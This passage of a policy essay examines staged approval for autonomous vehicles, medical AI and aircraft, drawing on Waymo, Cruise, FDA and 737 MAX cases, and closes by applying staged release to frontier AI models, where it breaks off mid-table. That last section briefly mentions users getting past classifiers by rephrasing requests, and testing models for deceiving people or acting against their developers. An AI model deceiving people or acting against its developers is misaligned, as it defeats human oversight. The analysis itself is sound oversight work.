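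A leading indicator is useful only if it is connected with harm, and engineers need to check that it is. Low-confidence detections might double because a new camera produces grainier pictures, with no effect on how early the shuttle brakes. They might also stay flat while the detector makes more high-confidence errors. Engineers can test an indicator against near misses, which are common enough to count within a few months. If near misses cluster on days when the indicator was high, it belongs in the permit.

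Regulators can also use signals that do not come from individual vehicles. Burton and McDermid propose that operators report how often they update the technical system and how often they have to change the safety case. Frequent changes to the case may mean that the people who wrote it understood the street poorly, or equally that the operator is unusually diligent. Frequent changes are therefore a reason to ask the operator questions, but not to narrow the service.

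### Notifiable events and an in-use regulator

In a 2022 report for the UK government, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation described how an in-use regulator might collect this information. The regulator would define "notifiable events", including collisions and near misses, that companies must report. It could add new kinds of event by issuing a notice, without waiting for a new law. For example, once reports about electric scooters came in, it could make every encounter with one notifiable.

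Companies would also check whether their vehicles stay within their operating limits, and regularly send the regulator totals on safety, fairness and privacy. They would have to build each vehicle so that someone can reconstruct the main decisions it made before an event. The regulator would set a common format for safety data, which would make it possible to spot problems that affect several manufacturers but look like bad luck to each one.

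After reviewing the reports, the regulator could order a change to the vehicle, impose sanctions or, in severe cases, withdraw the vehicle's authorization. The company would have to submit a revised safety case to get it back. An operator that notices a smaller problem could propose a change directly to the vehicle's developer.

The adjustable list is the best part of this design, but the regulator can add a new kind of event only after someone notices it, and that person usually works for the company. Also, if definitions are vague and each company decides for itself what counts as a near miss, the most honest and careful one will report the most and appear the most dangerous. A precise definition, such as "any braking above a stated force with a person within two meters", makes this less likely.

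Britain's full in-use regime is due to start only after the first commercial pilots, so supervision will be least developed during the pilots, when there is the least experience to draw on.

### From field data to the safety case

A report of a missed pedestrian is useful only if it changes somebody's confidence in a particular claim. *A Subjective Logic-based method* shows one way to update that confidence automatically, using the example of a program that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests, the program had found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a success rate of 95.7 percent. The researchers converted these results into amounts of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, as Herd and colleagues had done with test data, and added some uncertainty for doubts about the data set.

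They then ran the detector in a driving simulator. A frame counted as a violation if the detector missed at least half of the cones within a set distance. For every ten frames, the researchers formed an opinion about whether the detector was meeting its threshold. With *r* good frames and *s* violations, the amounts are

belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

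Ten good frames give a belief of 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.17, while seven good frames and three violations give a belief of 0.58 and a disbelief of 0.25.

If these frames were simply added to the earlier tests, even ten violations in a row would lower belief in the detector only from 0.956 to 0.952, because 2,440 tests outweigh ten frames. So after merging the new evidence with the old, the method moves some of the belief in the claim to disbelief, in proportion to the evidence of a violation. Confidence rises slowly while the detector works well, drops at once after a violation, and then needs a long run of good frames to recover. Much of the uncertainty remained in a short night-time scenario, correctly indicating that engineers need to gather more night data.

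This asymmetry suits safety work, but the researchers deliberately departed from Bayes' theorem to get it. The result is therefore better understood as an alarm level than as a probability of failure, and an assessor should not use it in calculating how long the next stage can be. The thresholds also need tuning, and the method treats successive groups of frames as independent, which camera frames rarely are. The largest obstacle is that on a real road somebody has to find out independently which cones the detector missed, whereas a simulator already contains every cone's position.

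The paper recommends acting only when a drop in confidence lasts for a set period or number of observations, so that the operator does not repeatedly switch the service on and off. This is sensible for changes to a safety case, but not for mechanisms that must respond immediately, such as brakes.

### Widen, hold, narrow or withdraw

At the end of a stage, the indicators and the revised safety case have to lead to one of four decisions. A workable rule might be:

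- Widen if the stage has produced the evidence that the permit asked for, engineers can explain every departure from the expected values, and a safety case for the wider use has passed review.
- Hold if nothing contradicts the safety case but the evidence is too thin to support a wider one.
- Narrow if an assumption has failed and engineers can identify the conditions in which it fails, so that new limits will exclude them.
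- Withdraw if an assumption has failed and nobody can tell how far the problem extends, or if the operator has concealed evidence.

Holding is the default, because otherwise the operator would benefit from missing evidence. The last two decisions cannot be left until the end of a stage. After a 2026 recall over flooded roads, Waymo had no complete remedy, so it tightened the weather limits on its vehicles in the meantime, according to its recall correspondence with NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator.

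Any such rule can lead to two mistakes: widening use too soon, and withholding a system that would have done good. Making one less likely usually makes the other more likely. Suppose the shuttle brakes hard four times in an average month, and the operator investigates any month with nine or more. If nothing has changed, about 2 percent of months will reach nine by chance, which gives a 23 percent chance of at least one false alarm a year. But if the true rate doubles to eight, a given month has only a 41 percent chance of triggering an investigation. Lowering the threshold to seven raises that chance to 69 percent, but it also causes a false alarm in about one month out of nine when the rate is still four.

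Matching the response to the strength of the evidence avoids this problem. After seven hard brakings, an engineer might spend an afternoon watching the recordings. Suspending the service should require stronger evidence, unless the recordings show something that could kill someone.

### Waymo's record on city streets

Waymo offers the best test of such a rule because its service has grown in steps and it publishes its mileage. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in comparable places. The reduction was 95 percent for crashes that caused serious injury or death.

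The human crash rate comes from police reports and traffic counts in the same counties, and covers passenger vehicles on ordinary streets. Waymo's analysts give more weight to the districts where the company's cars drive most, and they raise the rate because people fail to report about 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. Raising the rate favors the company, but without that adjustment the reduction would still be about 74 percent. The analysis counts every crash in which a Waymo car hit something or was hit, whoever was at fault.

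Outside researchers have reached a similar figure. IIHS examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81 percent fewer injury crashes than among human drivers. Results for all crashes serious enough to report to the police varied more, with 76 percent fewer in Phoenix, 35 percent fewer in San Francisco and 4 percent more in Austin, where there was little data.

Waymo acknowledges several limits to its comparison. It leaves out freeways, where the company had driven too little. It covers cities with hardly any snow and does not adjust for the time of day. It pools many software releases, because splitting them up would leave too few crashes to compare. It compares the cars with all drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones, so it does not show how the cars compare with sober, attentive drivers. It gives no separate figure for deaths, because the cars have not yet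 driven far enough to support one.

Even so, this record makes it hard to conclude that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers on these streets. Withholding them therefore also does harm. If another ten million miles went as well as the earlier ones and replaced human driving, they would prevent about 31 injury crashes. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study in which introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much better ones. The company obviously benefits from that conclusion, but a delay would still leave people hurt, even though nobody could identify them.

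A regulator has to decide about miles that nobody has driven yet. Suppose that in a new district the cars will either do as well as before or have twice as many injury crashes as human drivers. A regulator that wanted only to minimize expected injuries would open the whole district if it were 55 percent confident of the better outcome. It could instead allow a million miles first. The better outcome would produce about one injury crash and the worse one seven or eight, so the two would be easy to tell apart. For a fleet as large as Waymo's, a small stage takes little time and catches gross failures. The business-park shuttle would need more than fifty years to cover the same distance, so its operator has to rely much more on other indicators.

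### Closed lanes and school buses

In November 2025 Waymo opened driverless freeway rides to the public, the first such service in the United States according to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*. A year later the service covered the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

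The Washington Times (2026) reported that Waymo cars near Phoenix drove into freeway construction zones six times on two days in April 2026, and that seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure on May 18. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its software could fail to recognize a construction zone, or give too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles. It began installing new software on June 16, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026).

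Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents of Waymo cars entering closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. The next day, a Waymo car drove onto the shoulder of a freeway to get past police cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, California's DMV added a freeway ban to the company's permit, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noting that the problem had persisted despite an earlier restriction and corrective steps. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

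Waymo then took its cars off freeways in every market, the second time that year it had halted freeway rides in California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It also filed two recalls that cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo had no remedy yet except to stay off freeways. The other concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of him. Waymo had finished the update for this recall on November 6.

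The 82 percent figure could not have revealed the problem with closed lanes, because it excludes freeways and counts only crashes. Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, so they would not have been counted even if they had happened on city streets.

An average can also hide a serious weakness that causes injuries. Suppose a car meets some unusual situation once every 100,000 miles and injures somebody in one of every hundred such encounters. No regulator that looked at the situation separately would accept that injury rate, yet it would add only 0.1 injury crashes per million miles and lower the overall reduction from 82 to 80 percent. To find such weaknesses, people have to count failures per encounter, which means also recording the encounters that go well.

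Waymo's handling of school buses is an example from ordinary streets. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described a defect that made its cars set off again too early after stopping or slowing down for one. It said that it had updated all affected vehicles by November 2025. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles a year later to find out whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after it. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports that schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. Waymo replied that it had received no ticket over a school bus since March. A ticket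 requires someone to catch the car and issue a penalty, so this is weaker evidence than a count of every stop would be.

Still, California's response to the closed lanes was close to how a staged regime should work. The department acted on near misses before anybody was hurt, and it excluded the roads where the assumption had failed while letting the city service continue. But it could have acted sooner. The return to freeways after the June update was in effect a new stage, which had to test whether the cars would now stay out of closed lanes. If a single entry had been enough to end that stage under the permit, the ban would have come after the first autumn incident instead of the eleventh.

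### What Cruise told its regulator

All of this depends on reports, most of which come from the company whose permit is at stake. In August 2023 Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors, won permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Within days one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and Cruise halved its fleet at the DMV's request.

On October 2, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. Pulling over was the car's fallback, and it caused part of the harm. The safety case had to assume, wrongly, that the car would detect whether someone was underneath it.

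Cruise met DMV officials the next day. The department later said it had seen video only up to the first stop and had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff knew about the dragging before the meeting but did not mention it. The report found that they had intended to rely on the video to show it, and that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it.

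On October 24 the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were a danger to the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country two days later. According to a California State Assembly paper, Cruise is the only company to have lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a month later.

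With only the first half of the story, an official could reasonably have concluded that a human driver had caused the accident and that the Cruise car had reacted about as well as anyone could. That would have supported keeping the existing limits, but the missing half, in which the car dragged the pedestrian 20 feet, supported withdrawal. No statistical method could have corrected for the omission, because it would have treated the crash as an unlucky encounter.

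A regulator can rely less on the company's account of an incident if the permit requires the company to hand over the complete recording and vehicle data within a fixed time. Officials can then compare these with police reports, ambulance records and witness accounts. Penalties also affect whether a company reports honestly. If an honest report of a serious failure and a concealed one both lead to full suspension, a company may conceal the failure and hope it isn't discovered. Its staff have a better reason to speak up if the regulator narrows the permit's limits after an honest report and withdraws the permit only for uncontained dangers or deception.

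### When the promised evidence comes late

Medicine has used a related arrangement since 1992, when the US Food and Drug Administration became able to grant accelerated approval to drugs for serious conditions. The manufacturer shows an effect on a substitute measure, such as tumor shrinkage, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, such as longer survival. It must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients benefit. The arrangement exists because withholding a good drug from dying patients is also a serious error.

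The trials have often been late. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department reviewed 278 accelerated approvals and found that 104 had incomplete confirmatory trials. Of those 104, 35 had at least one trial past its planned completion date. The public insurance programs Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on drugs with overdue trials between 2018 and 2021.

Some of the later evidence was disappointing. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 approved uses of cancer drugs for more than five years. The agency had converted 29 to regular approval, manufacturers had withdrawn 10, and 7 were still unresolved. Confirmatory trials had shown that patients lived longer or better for only 20 of the 46 uses, so at least nine received regular approval without that evidence.

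Removing a drug from the market can take years even after a trial fails. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, received accelerated approval in 2011. Its confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the manufacturer contested the withdrawal and the drug remained on sale until April 2023.

Incentives explain much of this. Once a company can sell a drug, a further trial can only cost it money or lead to the drug's withdrawal. Patients who can get the drug from their doctor also have little reason to join a study that may give them a placebo. A robotaxi operator has the same reason to delay an analysis that might produce unfavorable results, although its vehicles collect data as they operate.

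In December 2022, Congress gave the agency the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Manufacturers now have to report progress about every six months, they break the law if they fail to pursue a trial diligently, and the agency has a faster procedure for withdrawing approval. A transport authority could do much the same with the shuttle. It could refuse to allow evening runs until the roadside cameras that check the detector are working and someone is on contract to analyze the pictures. It could also give the permission an end date, so that the operator loses the evening service if the analysis never arrives.

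## Deciding whether old evidence still counts after the system changes

Sometimes evidence is available on time but comes from a system that is no longer running. If the developers replace the shuttle's pedestrian detector, records from the old detector support the new one only if the relevant behavior has stayed the same, and someone has to show that it has.

For the door controller this is manageable, because a programmer can trace which parts a change affects and test them again. Programmers can't trace the effects of retraining the detector this way, and a small update can alter its results on pictures unrelated to the update. Suppose the developers retrain it with added pictures of half-hidden people. On 10,000 test pedestrians, the old detector missed 100 and the new one misses 80. The new detector finds 60 people whom the old one missed, but it misses 40 whom the old one found. If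 30 of those 40 use wheelchairs, the shuttle has become more dangerous for wheelchair users even though it misses fewer people overall. Testers therefore have to compare the two versions case by case and group by group.

In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd present a model safety case that requires developers to demonstrate "monotonic safety improvements", meaning that a change that improves one property must not unacceptably degrade others. This requirement is looser than its name, since something that improves monotonically never gets worse. It also leaves open how much degradation is unacceptable, and whether to measure it from the last version or the first. Much of the dispute over incremental approval is about which of those versions to use as the baseline.

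Doubts about each update also accumulate. If engineers give each of ten updates a 95 percent chance of being harmless, and their doubts are independent, the chance that all ten were harmless is only about 60 percent (0.95¹⁰). Developers of general-purpose AI models, who replace one generation with the next within months, have the same problem. Testing the current version directly avoids it but costs more.

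### Three ways to handle a change

The most cautious approach is to reassess the whole system after every significant change. European law leans this way. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that the Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", unless the provider described the change at the first assessment. But developers may respond by not updating at all. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the cost and paperwork of reassessment often lead manufacturers to sell medical AI with a model that never changes. Such a model can become less accurate as patients, equipment and medical practice change, so avoiding updates also carries a safety risk.

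Assessors can instead examine only what changed between versions. If the operator fits new brake pads, engineers repeat the brake trials and keep the detector's existing test results. This works as long as the assessor knows what else a change affects. A heavier battery has no connection to the camera, but it lengthens the stopping distance, so the detector has to find people sooner. An assessor who checks only the battery will miss this. Burton and McDermid list, among the challenges for systems that adapt themselves, how to avoid revalidating the whole system after each change.

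A regulator can also approve changes in advance. The developer describes what it intends to change and which tests each change must pass, and then needs no further permission as long as it follows the plan. The regulator has fewer small applications to review, but it has to judge updates that do not exist yet.

### Change control plans for medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone furthest with advance approval. Since the law changed in December 2022, manufacturers have been able to submit a "predetermined change control plan" with their application to sell a device. The agency explained what it expects in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and issued the current version of this guidance in August 2025.

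A plan has three parts, which the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) describes as interlocking. The manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make. It then sets out a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each change, with pass marks fixed in advance. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of each change alone, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. Under the 2024 guidance, tests should compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified one. If a change fails its tests and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record it and leave the change out.

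FDA recommends that the plan cover a limited number of specific, verifiable changes. These must keep the device within its intended use and, in general, for use with the patients and conditions the agency authorized. Changing the plan, or making a significant change outside it, normally requires a new application.

One of the agency's invented examples shows the limits of such a plan. A hospital monitor sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms. The manufacturer can release the retrained model if it gives fewer false alarms and still catches nearly as many emergencies as the original. If the model also turns out to predict emergencies before they begin, the manufacturer cannot advertise this without applying again, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. Similarly, a plan for the shuttle could cover retraining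 on new pictures from its three streets, but not adding an evening service.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) is a rare published account of such an update. It compares two versions of Fibresolve, a program that reads chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. Version 1 used only the scans. Version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and reverts to version 1 when the extra data are missing. Both versions assessed the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Version 2 identified 37 of the 83, up from 34 with version 1, and correctly ruled out the disease in 191 of the other 217, up from 188.

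The two versions disagreed about ten patients, and judging by the totals, version 2 was right about eight of them. This is weak evidence of improvement, since ten flips of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 11 percent of the time. But the plan only required version 2 to be no more than ten percentage points worse, and it clearly met that requirement.

Ten points is a generous margin. Version 1 found 41 percent of the patients with the disease, so an update could lose nearly a quarter of those detections and still count as "non-inferior". The plan limited such losses by also holding the update to the original device's fixed minimums, which were 30 percent of sick patients found and 80 percent of the others correctly ruled out. A second ten-point loss in detections would have fallen below the first minimum.

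The choice of patients is another weakness. Their records date from 2005 to 2018, and patients and scanners have changed since, so the test cannot show how well either version works on current ones. Using the same patients for both versions makes the comparison precise, but if a manufacturer tried many candidates on them and released the best, that candidate's score would be partly due to chance. FDA asks manufacturers how they will guard against this when they reuse test data.

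One careful update does not show how well the plans work in general. *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising medical AI that changes in use, reports that the agency had authorized more than 1,500 devices with machine learning by June 2026, and that manufacturers generally lock their models after authorization. The agency's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because that is not a reportable event, so a bad series of updates could go unnoticed for a long time. The plans also cover only changes that the manufacturer can predict when it applies, and *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* notes that makers of innovative devices often cannot predict them. The reform would nevertheless add such plans to the EU's rules for medical devices.

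### The objection that early weaknesses persist

Critics of incremental approval worry about lock-in. Once a regulator has approved a first version, later versions may only have to match it, whether or not it was any good. If the first detector was poor at detecting children, an equally poor successor would pass the comparison. The manufacturer also has a reason to keep the old design, because a new one would need a full assessment.

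Comparing each version of a system only with the previous one can let the system get worse over time. Drug researchers call the equivalent problem in their field "bio-creep". A "non-inferiority" trial tests only whether a new drug is worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. If each new drug is compared only with the one before, the drugs can become steadily less effective even though every trial succeeds.

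Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same process for medical AI. They scored each model on its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it finds, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. An update was acceptable if neither score fell by more than five points and at least one rose. They imagined a developer whose every update lost 2.5 points on one score and gained 1.25 on the other, alternating which score fell. Each update is acceptable compared with the one before, but after ten updates both scores are 6.25 points lower. When the simulated regulator compared updates only with the last approved version, the models consistently deteriorated in this way.

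Comparing every update with the first version is not enough either. In another simulation, the models improved for fifteen rounds and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. A regulator that compared them only with the weak first version approved almost everything, so the quality of the approved model swung widely. The researchers prefer policies that compare a candidate with every version approved so far. These policies prevented the decline in the first simulation and still approved most good updates.

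Such policies also have to limit how many harmful updates pass by luck. If a developer submits twenty harmful updates and each has a 5 percent chance of passing, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one gets through. Feng and colleagues therefore give the regulator a budget for wrong approvals, and each new test uses up part of it. In one version, the developer regains some of the budget by showing a clear improvement. However, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that these methods control the error rate only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. That condition fails when a hospital's patients change or when electric scooters appear on a street.

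### Predicate chains in US device clearance

Simulations show that lock-in and drift can happen. Medical devices provide a long record of what happens when a regulator judges new products by comparing them with older ones. Many devices reach the American market through a 510(k) notification, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with a still older device, so a chain of predicates can go back decades.

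In *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks* (2023), Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger traced these chains for AI devices cleared from 2019 to 2021, noting what task the software performed at each step and whether the manufacturer had recalled the device. More than a third of the AI devices descended directly from a device that contained no AI. In radiology, the software's task often changed along the chain, so an assessor could be comparing programs that did different jobs. The researchers found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI itself, which is mildly reassuring, though recalls are a poor way to detect gradual decline.

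The best-known failure involved a metal hip implant made by DePuy. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced it back through 95 earlier devices over five decades. Some of these were metal hips that surgeons had stopped using because they failed too often. DePuy recalled the implant in 2010, after data showed that about one in eight patients needed another operation within five years.

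A broader study by Kadakia and colleagues (2023) examined 510(k) devices that manufacturers had recalled between 2017 and 2021 for the most serious category of defect. Of the 127 devices with identifiable predicates, 56 had a predicate with a recall of the same severity. The share was much lower among similar devices without such a recall. This fits the objection, but some devices, such as pumps and ventilators, are dangerous whenever they fail, so related devices may share risks without one inheriting a flaw from another. The study also can't show how many of the defects a full assessment would have caught.

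Change control plans address part of this problem. When a manufacturer uses a device with a plan as its predicate, FDA requires a comparison with the version that existed before any changes under the plan, so a competitor cannot use a changed version that performs worse as its baseline. But once the agency clears a new application that includes the changes, the changed device can serve as a predicate, so the baseline can still shift from one application to the next.

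### What the Boeing 737 MAX inherited

The Federal Aviation Administration approved the 737 MAX in March 2017 as an amendment to a certificate it first issued for the 737 in 1967. When a manufacturer changes an existing aircraft type, it has to meet current requirements for the areas the change affects, but it can often meet older ones elsewhere.

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines and mounted them further forward, which made the nose tend to rise in certain maneuvers. To make the aircraft handle like its predecessor, engineers added MCAS, software that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. MCAS was originally meant for unusual high-speed maneuvers, but during development Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it could move the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The extended version relied on a single sensor to measure the angle of the oncoming air. Bad readings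 from that sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

Boeing relied on old evidence when it assumed that pilots would recognize an unwanted MCAS command on the 737 MAX and counter it within seconds, using a procedure they already knew from earlier 737s. In September 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption had left out the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off at the same time. Pilots' ability to handle a familiar fault without those alarms was weak evidence of how they would cope with repeated MCAS commands and several warnings at once.

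An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in October 2019 that the documents Boeing submitted contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete and integrated function. It also criticized the rule for changed aircraft because assessments under it did not adequately address how changes add up and interact. The panel recommended evaluating every change in the context of the whole aircraft, and in December 2020 Congress directed the FAA to revise its process along those lines.

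Boeing also had a financial reason to keep the differences small. According to the House transportation committee's final report of September 2020, Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a million dollars per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. Boeing also kept MCAS out of the pilots' manual. When a regulatory regime makes large changes expensive, companies have a reason to describe them as small.

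The MAX is only partly an example of a preserved weakness, though. MCAS was new, and the earlier 737s had a good safety record, but the MAX inherited assumptions about pilots and a design that made MCAS necessary. A wholly new aircraft would have had a more thorough review, but Boeing could still have made the same mistake about pilots' reactions. The case is stronger evidence against assessing differences in isolation than against building on an older design.

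### Remedies and their costs

Burton and McDermid suggest that regulators may have to requalify systems at regular intervals to keep them in line with the latest standards and best practice. An assessor would then ask whether the current shuttle is safe enough, regardless of earlier versions. This is the most direct answer to lock-in, because a weakness that was acceptable in the first year has to be justified again. However, each requalification costs nearly as much as a first assessment. If the interval is long, a bad version can run for years before anyone reassesses it, and if it is short, reviewers may start copying their previous report.

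An approval that expires puts the burden on the operator to renew its safety case or lose permission. Britain's five-year limit on permits for driverless passenger services works this way. Expiry works less well once people depend on the system. An official may hesitate to stop a town's only evening bus because its safety case is late, and patients who already have a hip implant still have it after its approval expires.

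A regulator can also limit cumulative change. The operator may make small updates freely until their combined effect since the last full assessment reaches a set amount, and then needs a new assessment. This rule directly targets creep, and it takes little work because testers only need to keep a copy of the old version and run it beside the new one. It is harder to apply to changes of different kinds, since there is no obvious way to add the effect of a heavier battery to that of a cheaper camera. The assessor has to convert both to a common measure, such as the expected number of injuries per million kilometers.

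None of this helps if the version at the last full assessment was mediocre by later standards. The regulator then has to compare the system with the current state of the art. Burton and McDermid mention a French principle under which a new system must be at least as good, overall, as the one it replaces. That prevents decline but doesn't require improvement. A rule tied to the best comparable system would force weak designs out, but the standard would keep rising, and small companies may be unable to meet it. The best system on paper may also be the newest, with the shortest record. The FDA already offers a middle course for some well-understood devices, whose manufacturers can show that the devices meet published performance criteria instead of comparing them with a predicate.

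### Ten acceptable changes

Suppose the shuttle's first approved detector finds 99.5 percent of pedestrians, and its safety case requires at least 98 percent. The permit lets the developers release any useful update that lowers the detection rate by no more than 0.25 percentage points from the previous version. Over two and a half years they make ten updates, and each lowers the rate by 0.2 points.

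| Update | Reason for the change | Pedestrians found | Expected misses in 5,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | First approved version | 99.5% | 25 |
| 1 | Smaller network for a cheaper computer | 99.3% | 35 |
| 2 | Fewer stops for plastic bags | 99.1% | 45 |
| 3 | Cheaper camera | 98.9% | 55 |
| 4 | Smoother braking | 98.7% | 65 |
| 5 | Lower power use | 98.5% | 75 |
| 6 | Fewer stops for shadows | 98.3% | 85 |
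| 7 | One detector for two shuttle models | 98.1% | 95 |
| 8 | Smaller image files | 97.9% | 105 |
| 9 | Fewer stops for reflections | 97.7% | 115 |
| 10 | New lens supplier | 97.5% | 125 |

Every update complies with the permit, and testing each one would give little cause for alarm. If testers use 5,000 new pedestrians for each version, the first update should produce about 35 misses instead of 25, but two equally good detectors would differ by at least that much about one time in five. By the tenth version, the detector misses one pedestrian in 40, up from one in 200 in the first. Nobody would have approved that as a single change, and comparing the 125 misses of the tenth version with the 25 of the first would have made the decline clear.

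The remedies would have stopped the decline at different points. An assessor who checked each version against the fixed requirement of 98 percent would have rejected the eighth update, when the shuttle was already missing almost four times as many people as at first. Yearly requalification against the same requirement would have passed the fourth version and failed the eighth, but only after it had been on the streets. A limit of half a point on the cumulative change from the first version would have blocked the third update, the cheaper camera, within the first year.

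That limit could also block a worthwhile change. Each needless stop for a plastic bag or a shadow can throw a standing passenger to the floor, so an update that makes fewer of these stops but misses slightly more pedestrians might still reduce injuries overall, if the radar catches most of the people the camera misses. Developers who reach the limit should be able to argue this in a full reassessment that counts injuries to passengers and pedestrians together, though they could hardly make that argument for the cheaper camera.

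## Applying staged release to frontier AI models

A permit can restrict a shuttle to certain streets, but a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, has no route to restrict. Within the same minute it may draft a will, repair a hospital's software and advise a teenager about a breakup, and its developer can offer it to hundreds of millions of people on the day it comes out. Burton and McDermid left such systems out of their proposal, so anyone who wants to release them in stages has to find substitutes for the shuttle's three streets, daylight hours and attendant.

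Developers can limit who uses a model, which tools it can operate, and which requests it answers. They usually limit requests with classifiers, which are smaller programs that screen requests and replies. A model that can only write text can do less damage than one that can send email and run programs. But users can sometimes get past a classifier by rephrasing a request, and even a thousand users will ask about almost anything. A small release therefore limits how many people use the model but hardly limits the situations in which they use it, which makes it more like London's fifteen robotaxis than the business-park shuttle.

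### From internal use to general access

OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in four sizes between February and November 2019, while outside researchers looked for signs of misuse. Each stage was a larger model that anyone could download, so OpenAI could stop releasing larger models but could not withdraw the ones already released. The strongest models now run on their developers' own computers, so a developer can widen or withdraw access to a single model.

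A frontier model's first users are usually the developer's own staff, who have it write code and run experiments. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The report covers its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks from automated research or from AI systems acting against their developers. If such an internal model appears between reports, the company has 30 days to publish an analysis, so outsiders may not learn of the risk until weeks after internal use began.

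In the next stage, selected outsiders get access. OpenAI has let independent testers examine early versions of its models since GPT-4. Testers of GPT-5 studied how well it worked alone on long tasks, whether it deceived people, and how much it could help with cyberattacks and laboratory work. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, only to selected organizations so that they could repair important software before such abilities spread. Anthropic also exempts some trusted users from its classifiers so that, for example, a vaccine researcher can ask questions the classifiers would otherwise flag.

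OpenAI first releases a new version of ChatGPT's model to a small share of users and compares their reactions with those of other users, a method called A/B testing. It then releases the version to everyone, sometimes within two days.

This sequence resembles staged approval, but the company that wants to widen access also decides whether to do so. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

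### Capability thresholds

A shuttle operator earns wider limits through good results in use. Frontier developers have also added capability thresholds, which are levels of ability beyond which a developer should have stronger safeguards, however well the model has behaved so far. Anthropic's policy has four thresholds, each paired with a claim that any frontier developer should be able to defend.

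| Ability that crosses the threshold | What the developer should be able to argue |
|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and small teams do not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model |
| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | The same holds for well-funded teams |
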